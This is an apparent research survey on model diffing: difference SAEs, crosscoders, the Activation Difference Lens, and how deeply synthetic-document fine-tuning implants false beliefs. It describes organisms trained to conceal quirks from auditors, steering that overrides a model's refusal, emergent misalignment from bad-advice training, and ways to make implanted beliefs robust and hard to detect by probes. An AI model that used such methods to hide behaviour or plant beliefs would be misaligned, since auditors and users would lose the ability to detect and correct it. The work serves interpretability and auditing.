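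The difference SAE kept its advantage when Dumas and colleagues used only chat-specific latents. Its latents closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, against 10–20% for those from the crosscoder and from an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The difference SAE had many more such latents, so they also trained a small version with only 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents and 37% with the most chat-specific ones.

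This is strong evidence that the difference SAE captures more of the behavioural change. But the test suits this SAE, because the patched vector is an estimate of the activation difference, which the SAE is trained to reconstruct. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything the two models share.

In the comments on *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a reader asked whether the two approaches could be combined. Dumas had not tried it but suggested a new loss, where e_chat and e_base are the crosscoder's two reconstruction errors:

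L = ‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² + 2λ e_chat · e_base, with λ between −1 and 0

At λ = 0 this is the usual reconstruction loss. At λ = −1 it becomes ‖e_chat − e_base‖², which penalizes only errors in the difference between the chat and base models. Dumas hoped a value in between would combine the strengths of both methods.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) later added a loss term for errors in the reconstructed difference. In its simplest form, their loss is a rescaled version of Dumas's, but they also reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and used only those latents to predict the difference. They cite the 2025 post for the diagnosis that crosscoders favour shared structure. On ten models with narrow, known changes, steering with the resulting latents could induce or suppress the trained behaviour. The method matched the Activation Difference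 Lens, a simpler technique from Dumas's group that uses no dictionary.

Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when the two models have different architectures. The models' activation vectors may then differ in length, and even if the lengths match, subtracting one from the other is meaningless because their coordinates do not correspond. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. Like Minder and colleagues, they used BatchTopK, and they divided the dictionary in advance into shared latents and latents that could reconstruct only one model's activations.

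With their crosscoder, they found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering against it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. In another comparison, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had not known about this difference.

However, most of the latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the more specific political latents appeared in only some training runs. In tests on artificial data, dividing the dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Minder and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they selected latents separately for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for initial screening and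 then checking every finding. They also had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the kind of comparison Dumas had studied.

### Tests with known answers

Dumas and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers put too much effort into improving SAE scores such as reconstruction error and sparsity, which did not make the tools more useful. Their own results give some support to this. The difference SAE reproduced chat behaviour much better than the chat SAE, even though it explained less of the variance in its training data (82% against 91%). These percentages are not directly comparable, because the difference SAE was trained on activation differences and the chat SAE on whole activations, which is another reason not to choose a method by this score.

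Chat models are also limited as a test because nobody has a full list of what chat training changed. Dumas and colleagues therefore began building diffing-toolkit, software for running several diffing methods on models with known modifications, such as a model trained on documents that contain new facts. They also propose using model diffing to explain particular behaviours, such as how reasoning models learn to backtrack. Other ideas are to analyse the changes in a model's weights directly and to amplify the effects of fine-tuning to reveal harmful behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

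A test with known answers should also include simple methods for comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only models' written answers. One asks a language model to describe the differences between pairs of answers and then groups the descriptions. The other runs the answers through a separate model and uses an SAE to find features that appear more often in one set of answers.

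The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The study did not test crosscoders or difference SAEs, so it does not show that looking at activations is unnecessary. But it does mean a dictionary method should have to find something that reading the answers would miss.

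One of their models might be such a case. Its developers had trained it to assume that the user is female, and neither method found this. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts. They think a method with access to the model's activations could plausibly have found it.

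## What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind and how firmly implanted facts are held

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual property, so it can serve as a test with a known answer. One way to build one is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat a false claim as true. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. In one set, the false claim is that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

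In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues found that many model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret. Training on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and simple tools can recover the subject from that change. Minder led the project and ran the experiments. Dumas gave strategic feedback throughout, contributed to the manuscript and implemented the evaluations of emergent misalignment.

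### The Activation Difference Lens

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs the models from before and after fine-tuning but none of the training data. It has three steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each position j, average the difference over all passages: δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_original,j).
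2. Insert δ_j into a Patchscope prompt and list the 20 most likely next tokens.
3. Steer the fine-tuned model with δ_j while it answers ordinary prompts, at the highest strength that keeps its answers coherent.

Averaging across passages removes most of what is specific to any one of them and keeps what fine-tuning added to all of them. For a version of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on cake baking, the Patchscope tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model instead began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

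At the most informative position, 20–80% of the tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of organism. These percentages are approximate because a language model judged relevance, and three judges agreed only moderately on individual tokens. But all three found far more relevant tokens in the difference than in either model's average activations.

A better test is whether the readings help an investigator who does not know the answer. Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out how fine-tuning had changed 33 organisms. Twenty had been given false facts through SDF, and six had been trained to give bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had been trained to hint at a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A separate model scored each answer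 from 1 to 5. For the SDF organisms, an answer had to identify the broad topic, such as cake baking, to score 2, and give details such as the temperature to score higher.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

How much the readings help depends on the agent. In an earlier LessWrong post about the work, Minder and colleagues used a weaker version of GPT-5 and reported 97% with the readings and 12% without them. The stronger agent did much better without them, so better agents could narrow the gap further.

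The readings also revealed the topic much more reliably than the details. In a reply under the post, one author reported that steering the original model with the difference made it write "scientific" documents about cake baking without the false facts. The difference therefore seems to encode the documents' subject and style more than their claims.

### Why the trace forms

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by always representing something like "this is about cake baking", whatever the text says. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activation:

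h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

The matrix P projects a vector onto the direction of δ, and I − P keeps everything else. If the trace is overfitting, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text.

In the Qwen and Llama models tested, the replacement harmed prediction of the fine-tuning documents and improved prediction of web text. In Gemma 3 1B, it harmed prediction of the fine-tuning documents but did not improve prediction of web text. Replacing other directions in Gemma did similar harm on web text, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed the model so much that any such replacement disrupted it. The test therefore supports overfitting in the Qwen and Llama models but is inconclusive for Gemma.

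### Mixing in ordinary text

If the shared topic causes the trace, unrelated training text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 SDF documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding one web sample for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. When they added as many web samples as documents, no agent averaged a score above 2.

The drawback was that some models learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also agreed with the false facts less often. Agreement fell less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. Updating all the model's weights, instead of the small set of added weights used for most of the organisms, left a slightly stronger trace.

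The LessWrong post had left open whether emergent misalignment partly depends on this kind of bias. Dumas implemented evaluations that address this question by comparing models trained only on bad advice with models also trained on ordinary chat data. Adding chat data weakened the trace, but agents with the ADL readings still beat the best agent without them. The models trained on both remained misaligned. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least, and this difference was much larger than the effect of adding chat data.

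These results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is merely an artifact of training only on bad advice. It could still depend on the trace, because part of the trace survived.

### Why ordinary chat training may be different

Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly trained model organisms are good substitutes for ordinary chat models. When they used ADL to compare the base and chat versions of three models, they found few or no clear traces. The main exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, and their relevance was uncertain.

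They also compared base models with chat models that had been taught a false fact through SDF. This difference included all of the chat training as well as the SDF, yet the agent identified the false fact's topic about as well as before. The narrow SDF stage had affected the difference more than the much broader chat training had.

The weak result for chat training is partly due to the test. Chat training has no single topic, and the researchers did not have the models' training data, so the judge could compare the tokens only with a generic description. ADL could easily miss a change in how a model answers if that change is not tied to particular words.

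Three models trained to interpret biomedical, food or remote-sensing images had more varied training examples than the other model organisms, and their traces were much weaker. An agent given the readings could still sometimes describe the training, so a specialised but varied dataset may also leave some trace.

### More realistic model organisms

Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. Later results suggest that this is not enough. Szablewski and colleagues, who thank Minder and Dumas for comments on their drafts, trained different versions of their model organisms to show a quirk about equally often. They then used activation oracles to look for the quirk in versions trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Mixing lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in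 two and made little difference in four.

The attempt to match the quirk's strength may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiment, mixing sometimes weakened the false belief, which could also have weakened the trace. But the two studies used different models and ways of reading them, so this is a guess.

How the quirk entered the model often mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues put it into the data for one of OLMo 2 1B's original post-training stages, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The quirks in the resulting organisms were usually among the hardest to identify with activation oracles or steering. Another method, which needs less compute, was to train a second model on an organism's answers. Oracles identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms. This may be because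 students are trained only on their teacher's ordinary answers, not on the unnatural text used to train the teacher.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes organisms that learned a quirk from synthetic documents and were then trained to conceal it, to make them harder to audit.

A fine-tuning trace may still be present when ADL gives a weak reading. Kocher and colleagues argue that ADL needs a very strong signal, whereas their own method, which compares output scores, can detect when a token's score rises even if the token remains unlikely. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, they grouped tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Some of what a diffing method finds may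 therefore be a by-product of how the researchers formatted the training data.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use ADL as one of several checks on an organism's realism. They also check whether it can still hold a conversation and answer general questions, and whether its reasoning looks like the original model's. They advise against adding chat data arbitrarily. Among the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, those trained on example conversations mixed with chat data had lost some of their conversational ability. They recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights back towards the original model:

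W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained, with q between 0 and 1

A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the trained behaviour. A reader of the LessWrong post expected a similar interpolation to match the mixing results. One of the post's authors instead expected it to resemble shorter training, in which even the first batch would push the model towards the narrow topic. Mixed data, by contrast, removes the advantage of learning such a strong bias. If this is right, merging should shrink the trace and the behaviour together.

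Making an organism realistic is also a separate goal from making it hard to read. In 19 of the existing organisms, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better when the model had kept more of its original abilities. An organism may be hard to read because it is damaged, so a method's failure on it is weak evidence of how the method would work on a deployed model.

### Whether a model believes an implanted fact

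A trace can reveal that a model's training was about cakes without showing whether the model accepts the false temperature. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, which they call belief depth. Stewart Slocum, who also trained the SDF models for the traces paper, designed and ran the main experiments. Minder and Dumas ran interpretability experiments on salience and gave feedback throughout. Belief depth has three criteria:

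- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks, even when the question does not mention it.
- **Robustness:** the model maintains the claim when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations on the claim resemble those on true statements.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, and some were about earlier events. Others were subtle technical errors or plainly false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

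They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and they used the most effective one. AlphaEdit changes selected weights to link a subject to a new object, such as the best baking temperature to 450°F. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many web pages.

Prompting and SDF both passed the generality test for most facts. Models given the cake fact used it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit usually changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs. But it is designed for single associations, so the researchers had to split each detailed story into many short edits. More edits did not reliably help, but the comparison still gives SDF an advantage because it can use whole documents.

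Only SDF did well on robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. Most SDF beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

The model held plainly false claims less firmly. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model "believes" the law therefore depends on what it is asked, which is a good reason to measure several kinds of behaviour.

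### Two tests with truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts implanted by prompting or SDF, the probes classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. But prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, so this result alone does not establish a firm belief.

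The adversarial probes were stricter because their training data included implanted falsehoods labelled as false. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to the probe dataset. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. A probe could thus use any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, as long as it also worked on a new fact.

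These probes detected most of the false facts. With SDF, they missed all the ones about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are weak evidence of deep belief, because the model had no contrary information. The three misses on earlier events are stronger evidence, because those claims contradicted text the model had already learned from.

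The researchers acknowledge that detecting an implanted falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it either, because a probe may be detecting differences between synthetic documents and ordinary text. The implanted true facts were meant to prevent this, since a probe that only recognised synthetic text would label them false too. But a sparse autoencoder analysis of one adversarial probe found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than web text did. The probe may have used these signs of unusual text, whether or not the model believed the claim.

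### Salience

SDF can also make a fact too salient, so that the model brings it up where the original model would not. For example, some documents contained a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the neurological disease ALS. A model trained on these documents could mention Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

Models could sometimes name the implanted fact when told they had recently learned something false, but they did so about as often when told the new information was true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models named the fact because it was salient, not because they recognised it as false.

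Adding an equal amount of web text reduced the problem, and also putting a special tag at the start of every synthetic document reduced it further. The researchers masked the tag in the training loss, so the model read it but did not learn to produce it. The model could then learn to bring up the subject when the tag was present. Ordinary conversations do not contain the tag, so the model mentioned the fact less often in them but still used it when relevant.

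Minder and Dumas looked for the same effect in activations. They averaged the differences between original and SDF versions of Qwen3 1.7B over 2,000 web texts, covering six implanted facts, and applied Patchscope and steering. Without mixing, the differences strongly encoded the implanted subject, as in the traces paper. Training on fewer documents reduced this encoding but weakened the belief. Adding web text to 8,000 synthetic documents reduced the encoding and preserved the belief, but required much more computation. Together with the losses in Llama 3.2 1B, this suggests that the drawbacks of mixing depend on the model and the training setup.

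Even with the tag and the web text, SDF models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often revealed the implanted fact, probably because the documents had presented it as surprising. For auditing experiments, the researchers recommend checking for such shortcuts and making sure the model writing the documents does not describe the fact as unexpected.
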